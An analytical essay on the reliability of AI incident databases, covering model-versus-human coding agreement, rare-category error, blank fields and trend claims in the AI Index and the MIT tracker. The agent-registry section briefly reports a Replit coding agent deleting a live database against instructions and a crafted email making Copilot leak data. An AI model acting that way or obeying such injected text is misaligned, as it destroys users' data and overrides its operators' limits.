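In April 2025, Mylius reported that early spot checks suggested the language model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. The scale apparently still ran from 0 to 10 then, so this figure doesn't apply to the current scale.

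The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test. The team chose ten AIID incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and classified each incident separately, following the instructions the models receive and using no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating.

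Experts rated the same articles using the same instructions. Before they discussed their ratings, their weighted kappa was 0.56 for EU risk level and 0.31 for harm severity, which is only "fair" agreement.

The kappa of 0.31 may be low partly for a technical reason. Each incident gets ten severity ratings, one for each type of harm, and most types don't apply to most incidents (a voice-clone scam damages no infrastructure). Many of the 100 ratings are therefore probably 1s, and when one rating dominates, kappa can be low even if coders usually agree. But the few ratings above 1 are the ones people want to chart, so this is only a partial defense of the scores.

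The team then compared eight models with the consensus, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time:

| Taxonomy | Ratings compared | Result with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several models met or beat the reviewers' agreement with each other |
| Cause | 30 | Every model beat it comfortably |
| Domain | 10 | Most models were close to it |
| Subdomain | 10 | Some models fell short by about one incident |
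| EU risk level | 10 | Four models scored below chance |

The four models below chance were Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2. The models had trouble telling the risk-level definitions apart. Of their errors, 43% were too high and 57% were too low.

To fix this, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, focusing on ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification separately, then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same rating on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

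A test on ten incidents can expose a badly worded prompt, but it is too small to rank models or estimate an error rate. When half the models do worse than chance on one question and fine on the others, the wording is at fault, and the MIT team was right to check it first. If a model matches the consensus on seven of the ten incidents, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The team treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

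The final result is weaker still, because the team wrote the clarifications to fix mistakes on these ten incidents and then measured the improvement on the same ten. The prompt may be better in general, but showing that requires testing it on incidents that weren't used to write it. The team plans a larger study and will hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for this purpose.

"Matching the human baseline" is also easier than it sounds. Suppose the two reviewers agree on six incidents out of ten and settle the other four by adopting one of their two answers. On average, each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight. A model that matches it on seven beats the baseline of six but does worse than the average reviewer. The reviewers have an unfair advantage because the consensus consists of their own answers, so a third reviewer who took no part in the discussion would give a fairer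 comparison.

### Why other studies report higher scores

Allmendinger and colleagues report much higher agreement for their pooled set of 9,001 incidents. Their main coder, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a kappa of 0.92 with a human across all the labels on 100 incidents. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, recoded a fixed 10% sample and agreed with Opus at 0.88 to 0.90 on MIT's 24 subdomains.

Part of the gap exists because they didn't score severity, where MIT's reviewers agreed least. The two models in their study also agreed less on some questions than on the subdomain. Agreement was 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system, and 0.73 to 0.80 on whether the harm arose in the system itself, in people's use of it or in society at large.

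Their codebook probably helped too. It required the models to support every label with a verbatim quote from the reports, and to answer "unknown" if no passage supported a value. It also set the order in which to apply the tie-break rules when more than one subdomain seemed to fit. MIT's experience with the EU risk levels suggests that instructions like these make a large difference.

The incidents differed too. MIT deliberately included rare domains such as "socioeconomic and environmental harm", where cases are hard to classify. Misuse makes up 43% of the pooled incidents and includes cases that are easy to recognize, such as deepfake investment scams. Allmendinger and colleagues also used newer models.

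The agreement between the two Claude models is weaker evidence than it looks. Models from one company probably share some habits, and if both misread a definition in the same way, the shared error raises kappa. The comparison with a human is better evidence, but it involves only one person, so it can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first. The 0.92 also covers all the labels together, so high agreement on easy labels could hide lower agreement on another.

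Across several studies, models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Mengesha and colleagues had human raters check whether incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles. The average kappa was 0.56 between two humans and 0.69 between the model and a human. They set aside one perfect score on chatbot incidents because the rater might have seen the model's labels. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified responses to incidents and found that a model agreed with each of two annotators more than they agreed with each other on 300 records. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), however, a model scored 0.76 against a human consensus on 100 incidents, below the researchers' reference level.

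The source text also affects classification. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* had three models classify 6,639 incidents, mostly security advisories written by engineers, plus 342 AIAAIC entries written like news. It warns that its counts for the AIAAIC harms are based on weaker measurement. All the databases charted for AI harm consist mainly of news.

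### What errors do to a rare category

Even a coder with a good kappa can get a rare category badly wrong. Two numbers determine the effect. Sensitivity is the share of incidents truly in the category that the coder puts there. Specificity is the share of all other incidents that the coder correctly keeps out. Together they give the share that appears in the chart:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

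The first term is the real cases the coder found, and the second is the false alarms. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and classifies 1,000 incidents:

| True share | Real cases found | False alarms | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 8 | 30 | 3.8% |
| 2% | 16 | 29 | 4.5% |
| 30% | 240 | 21 | 26.1% |
| 40% | 320 | 18 | 33.8% |

The chart is roughly right for common categories, though a little low. It shows a category with a true share of 1% at nearly 4%, and about four in five of the incidents flagged in that category don't belong there. The chart also understates real changes. If the true share doubles from 1% to 2%, the observed share rises by only a fifth.

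The MIT AI Risk Initiative has reported that 3% of incidents would count as "unacceptable" under the EU AI Act, meaning that the Act would prohibit the system. With a specificity of 97%, a database with no such incidents at all would show the same 3%. You can turn the formula around to see how much depends on that number:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

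If sensitivity is 80%, an observed share of 3% implies a true share of 2.5% when specificity is 99%, 1.3% when it is 98%, and zero when it is 97%. The actual specificity is unknown, and even a model that raised no false alarms on ten incidents outside the category could have a specificity as low as 74%.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the "unacceptable" share has also risen every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. A constant error rate can't cause a rise, but the error rate can change with the mix of incidents. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of car crashes and 5% of deepfakes. If deepfakes grow from one-fifth to three-fifths of the database, with crashes making up the rest, the observed share rises from 1.8% to 3.4% even if no incident is truly unacceptable. AIID has shifted sharply toward generated video, voices and images, which now account for about half of its incidents,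 so this explanation is worth checking before citing the rise.

The tracker's claims about large categories are more reliable. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Errors of a few percent could change the size of a rise in a large category, but they are unlikely to create a large rise on their own.

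### When a new model recodes old incidents

In June 2025, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) reclassified its whole dataset with a new version of the tool and changed the severity scale from 0–10 to 1–5. The MIT team plans to reclassify the data again with the model and prompts from the 2026 pilot. Each reclassification can change the charted results for past years, even without new information about those years.

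Suppose the true share of a rare category is 1% every year, and the tracker replaces the model above with one that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. The observed share for 2021 falls from 3.8% to 1.4%. The new figure is closer to the true share, but the website no longer shows the old one, which people may already have quoted.

If the team used the new model only for new incidents, the chart would show the harm falling by more than half, from 3.8% before the changeover to 1.4% after it. Recoding every incident is better because it avoids this break in the series, but it doesn't guarantee equal errors across years. The model may do worse on years with shorter reports or different kinds of incident.

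Some of the change in category counts is random. A model that gives the same rating 94% of the time will change some labels each time it runs again, and in a category with ten incidents, two changed labels can shift the count by 20%.

Other changes are real corrections. The cause of the Toyooka bus incident is unknown, but a model that must choose between AI and human will still assign one of them. If the city later announces that an operator made a mistake, the next recoding should change the label for 2026.

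An analyst needs both the old and new labels to tell corrections from noise. AIID marks the MIT codes as machine-classified and has a field for the version of the prompt that produced them, as its entry for the Dutch case shows. If a chart gave this version and the date of the data, readers could check whether a change between two editions came from the incidents or from how they were coded.

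## Fields left blank in AI incident records

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that AIID has entries in its core fields for nearly every incident. But harm type, severity and cause come from taxonomies that outside groups contribute, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database.

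### How many incidents have codes

In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET harm codes and 188 with GMF codes for technical failure, out of just over 750 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). CSET reports coding nearly 300 incidents. AIID's *CSETv1 Charts* show 268 sector labels, and one incident can have several, so the website may not include every incident CSET coded. AIID has more than doubled in size since the 2024 count.

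| Codes | Incidents coded | Share of about 1,800 | Coverage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm codes | Nearly 300 | 16% | June 2024 |
| GMF failure codes | 188 (in 2024) | 10%, if coders have added none since | 2024 or later |
| MIT codes, copy on AIID | 988 | 54% | Probably spring 2025 |
| MIT codes, tracker website | 1,600 | 88% | Probably summer 2026 |

No incident after June 2024 can have a CSET code, so a chart of CSET harm types by year would show AI harms falling to zero in 2025.

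The MIT codes on AIID seem to have a cut-off too. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 988 coded incidents, about the size of the whole database in the spring of 2025, when Mylius announced the codes. On the tracker's own website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents, close to the total at the end of July 2026, when Atherton reported that the ID numbers had reached 1618.

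The share of incidents in the misuse domain depends on which copy of the data an analyst downloads. In AIID's copy, it is 283 of 988 (29%). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a later version of the tracker's data, in which it is 567 of 1,498 (38%). Recoding could explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the 510 extra incidents, since AIID has recently added many deepfakes and scams.

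These blanks are fairly easy to handle, because they depend mostly on when an incident entered the database, and AIID's editors know that date. An analyst can end the chart where the coding ends. But CSET's annotators coded fewer than half of the incidents even in the period they covered. If they picked the more striking cases, the uncoded incidents may differ from the coded ones.

### What an empty cell means

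The instructions for CSET's annotators, which the AI Incident Database hosts, tell them to do different things in different fields when the sources don't settle a question:

| Field | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Year of the incident | Estimate it if possible, otherwise leave it blank |
| AI tools and methods | Enter "unclear" |
| Type of data the system used | Record a likely type, but record nothing if still unsure |
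| Was it in the entertainment industry? | Answer "maybe" |
| Abnormal operating conditions | None given, and the field is "most often blank" |

A blank year means that nobody could estimate the year. A blank in the abnormal conditions field could mean that conditions were normal or that the reports didn't describe them. Software that counts empty cells would count both cases together.

The chart of unequal treatment has the same problem. It shows 139 labels, such as race (43) and sex (21), but only two of them are "none," and "unclear" has no count. If the chart covers at least the 214 incidents that had codes in 2024, then 75 or more have no entry. Most of those probably involved no unequal treatment, but nobody can confirm this from the chart. CSET handled its central question, the level of tangible harm, better by requiring annotators to write a note explaining any "unclear" or blank answer.

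Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is *unavailable* to the editors from information that is *unattainable* for anyone. For example, information is unavailable when a company knows which model it was running but doesn't tell the press. If the system's logs have been deleted, not even the company can find out what happened. Whether a harm would have occurred without the AI system can also be unattainable, since nobody can rerun the event without it.

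GMF's coders have an alternative to leaving a blank, which is to label a guess as "potential." The counts on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page show how much the guesses matter:

| Technology | Known | Potential | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual object detection | 74 | 22 | 96 |
| Image segmentation | 50 | At most 20 | At most 70 |
| Convolutional neural network | 47 | 39 | 86 |

Convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition, rank third if an analyst counts only known technologies and second if the analyst also counts potential ones. The combined totals are correct only if no incident has the same technology under both labels. If coders had left the field blank instead of recording potential technologies, analysts could not see this uncertainty.

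The names of developers and deployers are often missing as well. TIME magazine reported that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Agarwal and Nene found that "unknown" was the fourth most common deployer in AIID in 2024, with 23 incidents, after Tesla, Facebook and Google. The 2026 editors' guide discourages the "unknown" tag, so the count of unknowns could fall without editors learning anything new.

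Suppose the records name company A as the developer in 12% of incidents and company B in 8%, and that 34% have no known developer. Company B's true share could be anywhere from 8% to 42%, so it might well be ahead of A. The blanks are also unlikely to be spread evenly across companies. A reporter can recognize a video generator by its visible watermark, so a company that marks its output may be named in more records than one that doesn't.

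Some blanks exist because a database has no field for the information. Agarwal and Nene found that AIID and AIAAIC have only six fields in common. AIID has one other field, for the harmed parties, and AIAAIC has 12 others, including country, sector and type of harm. Combining AIAAIC's 905 entries and AIID's 657 in one table would leave about 30% of the cells empty, even if every entry were complete in its own database. AIAAIC shares its harm data only with premium members. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge the severity of an incident from either database.

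### A severity scale with no "unknown"

The MIT tracker has a severity score for every incident it covers, but its scale has no value for "unknown," so missing information doesn't show up as a blank. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the lowest level for each type of harm, "Negligible," includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a news story doesn't mention money, the incident gets the lowest score, 1, for financial loss.

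MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, gave experts a version of the scale in a survey about future AI risks. In that version, the lowest level of physical harm runs from no injuries to minor ones, and the lowest level of financial loss runs from nothing to $10,000. A score of 1 can therefore mean three different things, as these invented voice-clone scams show:

| What happened | What the news story reports | Financial score |
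|---|---|---|
| The victim hung up and lost nothing | She lost nothing | 1 |
| The victim lost $4,000 | She lost $4,000 | 1 |
| The victim lost $50,000 | How the scam worked, with no mention of a loss | 1 |

The third scam scored a 1 but would get a 2 with full information. An average of the scores would include this error, and a reader could not tell from the scores which 1 was wrong.

That is why the tracker's many 1s for environmental damage are hard to interpret. It also weakens the finding, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page, that fewer incidents each year have a "negligible" score for toxic and malicious content. The decline could come from the growing number of deepfakes or from reporters describing the content in more detail.

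The tracker's data has columns for confidence and for notes on missing information. Mylius explains that the tool checks whether the reports contain enough detail and gives each incident a confidence rating. Mylius also traced some of the widest gaps between human and machine scores to sparse or inconsistent reports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyzed 44,940 severity scores from the tracker but did not use these columns to calculate its results. An analyst could redo a chart without the low-confidence incidents to see whether it changes, but the check would be imperfect because the rating applies to a whole incident, and a report can describe the injuries in detail without covering the cost.

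People have trouble with this scale too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists incomplete reports among the likely reasons that the two reviewers in its June 2026 pilot disagreed. The reviewers could not answer "unknown," so if a story described a wrecked car but not the driver, one might give a 1 for physical harm because the story reported no injury, and the other a 2 because the driver was probably hurt.

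Adding that answer would be a small change, and Allmendinger and colleagues included such an answer in their codebook. The MIT team already plans to reclassify the whole database, which would be a good time to add it.

### Bounds on the early CSET scores

Coders using CSETv0, the earlier version of the CSET taxonomy, could mark severity as unclear, so it is possible to work out how much the unclear cases matter. The AI Incident Database lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. That makes 18 known to be moderate or severe, and their share depends on what you do with the 16:

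| Treatment of the 16 unclear incidents | Moderate or severe | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 18 of 83 | 22% |
| Count them as negligible | 18 of 99 | 18% |
| Lowest possible (none moderate or severe) | 18 of 99 | 18% |
| Highest possible (all moderate or severe) | 34 of 99 | 34% |

Counting unknowns as negligible always gives the lowest possible share of serious harms. The MIT scale does this whenever a report omits a harm.

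The total of 99 incidents may be one short, because several other fields on the same page add up to 100. The page lists at most five values per field, but the severity scale has a sixth, "Critical," for harm to many people or on a national scale. The hundredth incident might be critical, or its severity might be blank. Either way, the highest possible share would be 35%, and the lowest would be 18% or 19%.

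The true share is probably in the lower half of that range. Journalists rarely leave a death out of a story, so few of the 16 are likely to be fatal. But the scale also covers damage to finances and civil liberties, which news stories often describe vaguely.

The coders were much less sure whether any harm had happened. They recorded 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. The share with actual harm is 73% if you drop the unclear cases, but could be anywhere from 41% to 85% if you include them. Severity ratings don't show whether harm occurred, because CSET's definitions include harm that nearly occurred, so an incident in which a car almost killed someone can be rated "Severe."

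For deaths, the same taxonomy tells coders to mark "false" if there is no evidence that anyone died, and the result is 92 false and 8 true. The Seshat team also converted a lack of evidence into a "no," but did so in its code, while CSET wrote the rule into the definition, where readers can see it. The rule does little damage here because deaths usually make the news. Applied to a harm such as lost wages, it would hide most of the unknowns.

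Language models also seem to leave questions open less often than people do. CSET's coders marked intent as unclear in 24 of their 100 incidents. The model that assigned the MIT codes chose "Other," the value for intent that is not clearly specified, in 12 of 988. The incidents and definitions differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is hard to believe that the news reports behind the MIT codes left intent unclear only 1% of the time.

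### A registry that codes silence as unknown

The most thorough test of how coding choices affect a result comes from a newer, narrower database. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected events involving AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running commands or sending emails. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record links to a source and includes a supporting quotation.

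The registry separates *realized harm*, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes, which counts as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The title of a paper about the flaw describes it as a real-world exploit, but Kumar and colleagues recorded it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

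For guardrails, the controls meant to stop an agent from doing damage, the codebook treats missing information in a source as "unknown, not evidence that no guardrail existed." In 390 of the 487 records (80%), the source does not reveal how the controls performed. For any yes-or-no question about their performance, such as whether an attacker got past the guardrail, the lower and upper bounds on the share of yes answers would therefore be 80 percentage points apart. Kumar and colleagues leave control outcomes out of their statistics and point out that people seldom report controls that worked. None of the 487 records shows which tools the agent could use.

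The registry's coding is less strict about realized harm. Every record is coded as either realized or not realized, and the Copilot case shows that undocumented harm is coded as not realized. An attacker might have used the same weakness against a customer who never noticed. The registry's figures are therefore shares of records with documented harm, and the true shares could be higher.

### How the 24% headline moves

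In the abstract, Kumar and colleagues report that 81 of 336 records (24%) involved realized harm. The 336 are what they call the primary population: events in which the system was generative AI and the agent itself acted, as opposed to being the target of an attack or giving a person advice. The share is different for other populations:

| Population | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
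| Generative AI, agent acted (primary) | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Primary, high-confidence records only | 314 | 70 | 22% |
| Generative AI, any role | 441 | 140 | 32% |
| Any system, agent acted | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| Full catalog | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The increase from 24% to 33% comes from adding 44 records, 43 of which involved realized harm. They match the registry's 44 records of physical machines that run on other kinds of AI. The registry mostly records such machines after they have injured someone or damaged something.

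Sources affect the share of records with realized harm as much as definitions do. One independent security research site, embracethered.com, is the first source for 75 of the 336 primary records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Without them, the share rises to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 40% (67 of 166). Kumar and colleagues do not offer these as better estimates, since excluding half the records because their sources contributed many would not be a sound way to measure harm.

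The usual 95% confidence interval for the 24% is 20% to 29%, which assumes the records are independent. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for records that share a source, by resampling whole websites instead of single records, the interval widened to 15% to 38%.

They also tested their own judgment calls. For 113 records, they had marked the agent's role as debatable. An example of the kind of problem would be an agent that drafts a harmful command which a person then approves, where coders could reasonably say that either of them acted. For this test they used the 380 records of any system in which the agent acted. The published counts show roughly how the bounds arise:

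1. Of the 380 records, 65 are debatable, and 24 of those involved harm. The other 315 are not in dispute, and 100 of them involved harm (32%).
2. For the lowest share, an analyst decides that the agent did not act in the 24 harmful cases but did act in the other 41. That gives 100 of 356, or 28%. Moving in harmless debatable records from outside the 380 lowers it to 27%.
3. For the highest share, the analyst keeps the 24 harmful cases and removes the 41 harmless ones, which gives 124 of 339, or 37%. Moving in harmful debatable records from outside raises it to 42%.

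So the bounds are 27% to 42%, around a coded figure of 33%. They don't apply to the 24% headline figure, which falls below the range because it describes a different population. They also cover only doubt about who acted, not about whether harm occurred.

### How an event came to light

Kumar and colleagues sorted the records by how each event became public, and this turned out to predict realized harm almost perfectly. These figures are for the full catalog of 487:

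| Route to disclosure | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure (a flaw reported before anyone is known to have exploited it) | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In the top two rows, 89% of the 202 field events involved harm, compared with 2% of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. In one research demonstration that involved harm, the attackers' code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part.

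The 38% for the full catalog therefore mostly reflects how many records came by each route. If security researchers reported 200 more flaws next year, two of which had harmed someone, the share would fall to 27% (186 of 687) even though nobody would be safer.

The same mixture explains the most quotable pattern in the data. In the primary population, the share with realized harm rises with how independently the agent acted, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. But the share of records that come from field events rises in almost the same way. This table adds up the paper's counts for the 336 primary records:

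| Autonomy | Records | Realized harm | From field events | Harm among field events | Harm among disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs human approval | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Within each disclosure route, autonomy makes little visible difference to how often events involved harm. Field events usually did at every level of autonomy, and demonstrations almost never did. Kumar and colleagues made a similar comparison for the full catalog by calculating the share of events involving harm in each autonomy group if all the groups had the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous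 ones. They warn against relying on these figures because the catalog has only a few field events for systems that need approval.

None of this shows that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents do more damage, more of their records will come from field events, and a comparison within each route would hide that effect. Testing this would require knowing how many agents of each kind were running and how often they failed, and the registry records neither. The autonomy label also describes how independently the agent acted in the event, so it partly depends on how the event unfolded. For example, Kumar and colleagues classed Copilot as an assistant in the email case because the leak happened while a user was working with it.

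### Who assigned the labels

One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels visible. This helps catch slips but is a poor way to measure agreement, because a reviewer who sees "fully autonomous" already filled in is less likely to choose something else. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and report no agreement score. The 27% to 42% bounds have a related limit, since they cover only the labels the team recognized as debatable.

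The registry also has a declared conflict of interest. The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, which could affect the events they looked for and the labels they gave them. The live version, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, sorts records using that company's own risk taxonomy. A seller of agent security would presumably benefit from a long list of incidents and a high share that caused harm. The researchers don't push that message. They repeatedly warn that their figures are not failure rates, and they lowered the share of harmful incidents by recording the Copilot leak as only a demonstration. Less visible choices, such as where to search and which events count as agent incidents, are harder for outsiders to check. When the team froze the data, a corrections process independent of the employer was still only planned.

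The paper's supporting files include the data, the codebook and a log of which candidates the team merged. A second group could therefore recode a sample of the records from the sources, without seeing the original labels, and calculate the missing agreement score.

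## From yearly counts to claims about trends

Most people who quote an incident database see a yearly total, or a claim that some kind of harm has tripled, but never see the database's blank cells. The most quoted totals come from the AI Index, the annual report of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI).

### Four editions of the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Technical AI Ethics* (2023) took its incident figures from AIAAIC and reported that the number of incidents and controversies had "increased 26 times since 2012." The series stopped at 2021 because AIAAIC had not finished verifying its 2022 entries, according to The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023).

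The next edition's chapter, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024), instead took its figures from AIID and mentioned AIAAIC only in a footnote. The same chapter a year later (Reuel, 2025) also used AIID, as did *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026).

| Edition | Database | Latest year | Stated growth | Total this implies for the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIAAIC | 2021 | 26 times since 2012 | Not calculable |
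| 2024 | AIID | 123 in 2023 | Up 32.3% | 93 |
| 2025 | AIID | 233 in 2024 | Up 56.4% | 149 |
| 2026 | AIID | 362 in 2025 | "up from 233 in 2024" | 233 |

The total for 2023 is 123 in one edition and 149 in the next. AIID's editors added a net 26 incidents to that year after Stanford first counted it, a 21% increase. Both later editions have a footnote warning that totals for past years keep changing. In the 2026 edition, the footnote just before it justifies the choice of AIID by its "reliability and stable incident records."

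The total for 2024, however, is 233 in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. Either AIID's additions and removals for 2024 canceled out over a whole year, which seems unlikely, or Stanford HAI reused the old figure. It makes a difference to the growth rate:

| Comparison | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 149 to 233, up 56% | 233 to 362, up 55% |
| First count against first count | 123 to 233, up 89% | 233 to 362, up 55% |
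| First count against a count revised for a year | 149 to 233, up 56% | 282 to 362, up 28% |

The 282 is hypothetical and assumes that the 2024 total grew by 21%, as the 2023 total had. Growth slowed sharply on either consistent basis. The published figures make it look steady because one compares a new count with a revised count and the other compares two new counts. Comparing first counts is probably fairest, since both years then had about the same time to accumulate records, but this works only if editors entered records equally promptly in both years.

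Claims about trends since 2012 or 2013 are weaker still. AIID launched in 2020 and AIAAIC in 2019, so people added all the earlier incidents retrospectively. Reuel wrote in 2024 that incidents had grown "by over twentyfold" since 2013. There were 123 incidents in 2023, so that implies at most six in 2013. If someone searching newspaper archives found six more from 2013, the growth would be about tenfold.

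### How the numbers travel

The Our World in Data chart switched from AIAAIC to AIID along with the AI Index. Baselight's *Number Of AI Incidents And Controversies, 2012–2021 (AI Index, 2023)* is a copy of the earlier series, which used AIAAIC. The version that Giattino and colleagues published from the 2025 AI Index uses AIID but still has "controversies" in its title, although AIID doesn't collect them. The April 2026 update, Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), also keeps the word.

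Both versions come with a warning that the database probably misses many incidents, and the update adds that this is especially likely where there is less media coverage. These are sensible warnings about the yearly totals, but a reader could accept them and still take the rise at face value. Stanford's own text included a caution about the rise, which Reuel attributed in both 2024 and 2025 to wider use of AI and greater public awareness. Neither set of notes on the Our World in Data chart mentions awareness.

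Newspapers may report the figure without any of its caveats. In *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024*, an infographic for the Kenyan newspaper *The Star*, Wanyoike (2025) wrote that the number "had surged to 233" and that this "dramatic rise" pointed to growing challenges in deploying AI safely. The total is correct, but the infographic omits Stanford's two explanations for it.

TIME magazine was more careful. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents "rose 50% year-over-year from 2022 to 2024" and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total, but also quoted Atherton's view that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Using the MIT tracker's categories, Booth reported that malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. If those category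 figures also covered only ten months, a harm reported at the same monthly rate as in 2024 would appear to have dropped by 17%.

Even the total for a single finished year depends on who counted. The news site Cybernews counted 346 AIID entries for 2025, according to TechRound (2026), while Stanford counted 362. The two counts probably used copies of the database from different dates.

The gap is wider for deepfakes. Cybernews classed 179 of its 346 incidents (52%) as deepfakes, while The National's *When AI goes wrong* (July 2025) put them at almost a third of each year's incidents since 2023. If both used the same definition and incidents came at an even pace, deepfakes must have made up about 70% of incidents in the second half of 2025. More likely, Cybernews counted more kinds of material as deepfakes. Comparing the two articles would show a steep rise that may only reflect this difference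 in coding.

### Testing the claims

Recorded incidents are the product of use, harm per use, and the share of harms that get recorded. Growth works the same way:

growth in records = growth in use × growth in harm per use × growth in share recorded

From 2024 to 2025, AIID's records grew by a factor of 1.55. Any one of the three factors could have produced this alone.

The ChatGPT figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected give a rough sense of how AI use grew. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, so its average for 2025 was about 2.6 times its average for 2024. If all AI use had grown like that, and the share of harms recorded had stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by about 40%. This isn't a serious estimate, because the incidents include harms unrelated to ChatGPT use, such as false face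 matches. But it is as good a reading of the 55% rise as "AI is getting more dangerous," and someone looking only at the bar chart would be unlikely to think of it.

Stanford's explanations, wider use and greater awareness, are the first and third factors in the same scheme. Neither implies that AI systems do more harm per use, although *The Star* presented the number roughly that way.

A very large rise in recorded incidents must be mostly real if the harm nearly always becomes public. If editors already record half of all fatal robotaxi crashes, for example, better recording can at most double the count. But editors record only a tiny fraction of AI scams, so that count could grow eightfold just because one person starts reading fact-checking sites every morning. The size of TIME's eightfold rise over three years therefore doesn't show that it is real. I still expect much of it is, because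 the tools for making convincing fakes became much cheaper and better in those years, as Booth notes.

The year 2022 is also a poor baseline for measuring growth. Chen and colleagues found that AIID took in unusually few reports that year because of a problem with data collection, so increases since 2022 look larger than they otherwise would.

### A falling share of a steady count

The MIT tracker's best-known statements are about shares of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports "a clear rise year on year" in the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and a fall in the share due to lack of capability or robustness, meaning that the system wasn't good enough or failed in unfamiliar conditions. That falling share doesn't by itself show that AI systems are becoming more reliable.

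Suppose that AIID gained exactly 50 robustness failures every year, and use the AI Index's totals:

| Year | All incidents | Robustness failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 50 | 34% |
| 2024 | 233 | 50 | 21% |
| 2025 | 362 | 50 | 14% |

The share falls by more than half even though the number of failures doesn't change. It would fall even if failures rose 20% a year, from 50 to 60 to 72, because total incidents grew faster. A share falls whenever its category grows more slowly than the total, and deepfakes have pushed the total up quickly.

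A simple check is to leave deepfakes out of the total. With Cybernews's figures for 2025, a category with 40 incidents would be 12% of all 346 incidents, but 24% of the 167 that don't involve deepfakes. If the robustness share still fell without them, the claim would be more interesting. The yearly counts, which the tracker's interactive chart can display, would be better still.

The robustness claim has also become weaker. In an older version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative wrote that the share "has been decreasing each year since 2021." The current wording is "has been decreasing between 2021 and 2025," which could still be true if the share rose in one of those years. An earlier version from the MIT AI Risk Repository also reported a rise in "unacceptable" incidents under the EU AI Act, which the current list of insights omits.

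The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that incidents with a high national security impact "almost tripled," from 10 in 2023 to 29 in 2024. All incidents grew by 56% between those years, and the same growth would have produced about 16 high-impact incidents in 2024. An excess of 13 would arise by chance about one time in ten. Since a language model assigned the scores, a few borderline ratings could also account for much of that excess.

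### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 and 2025

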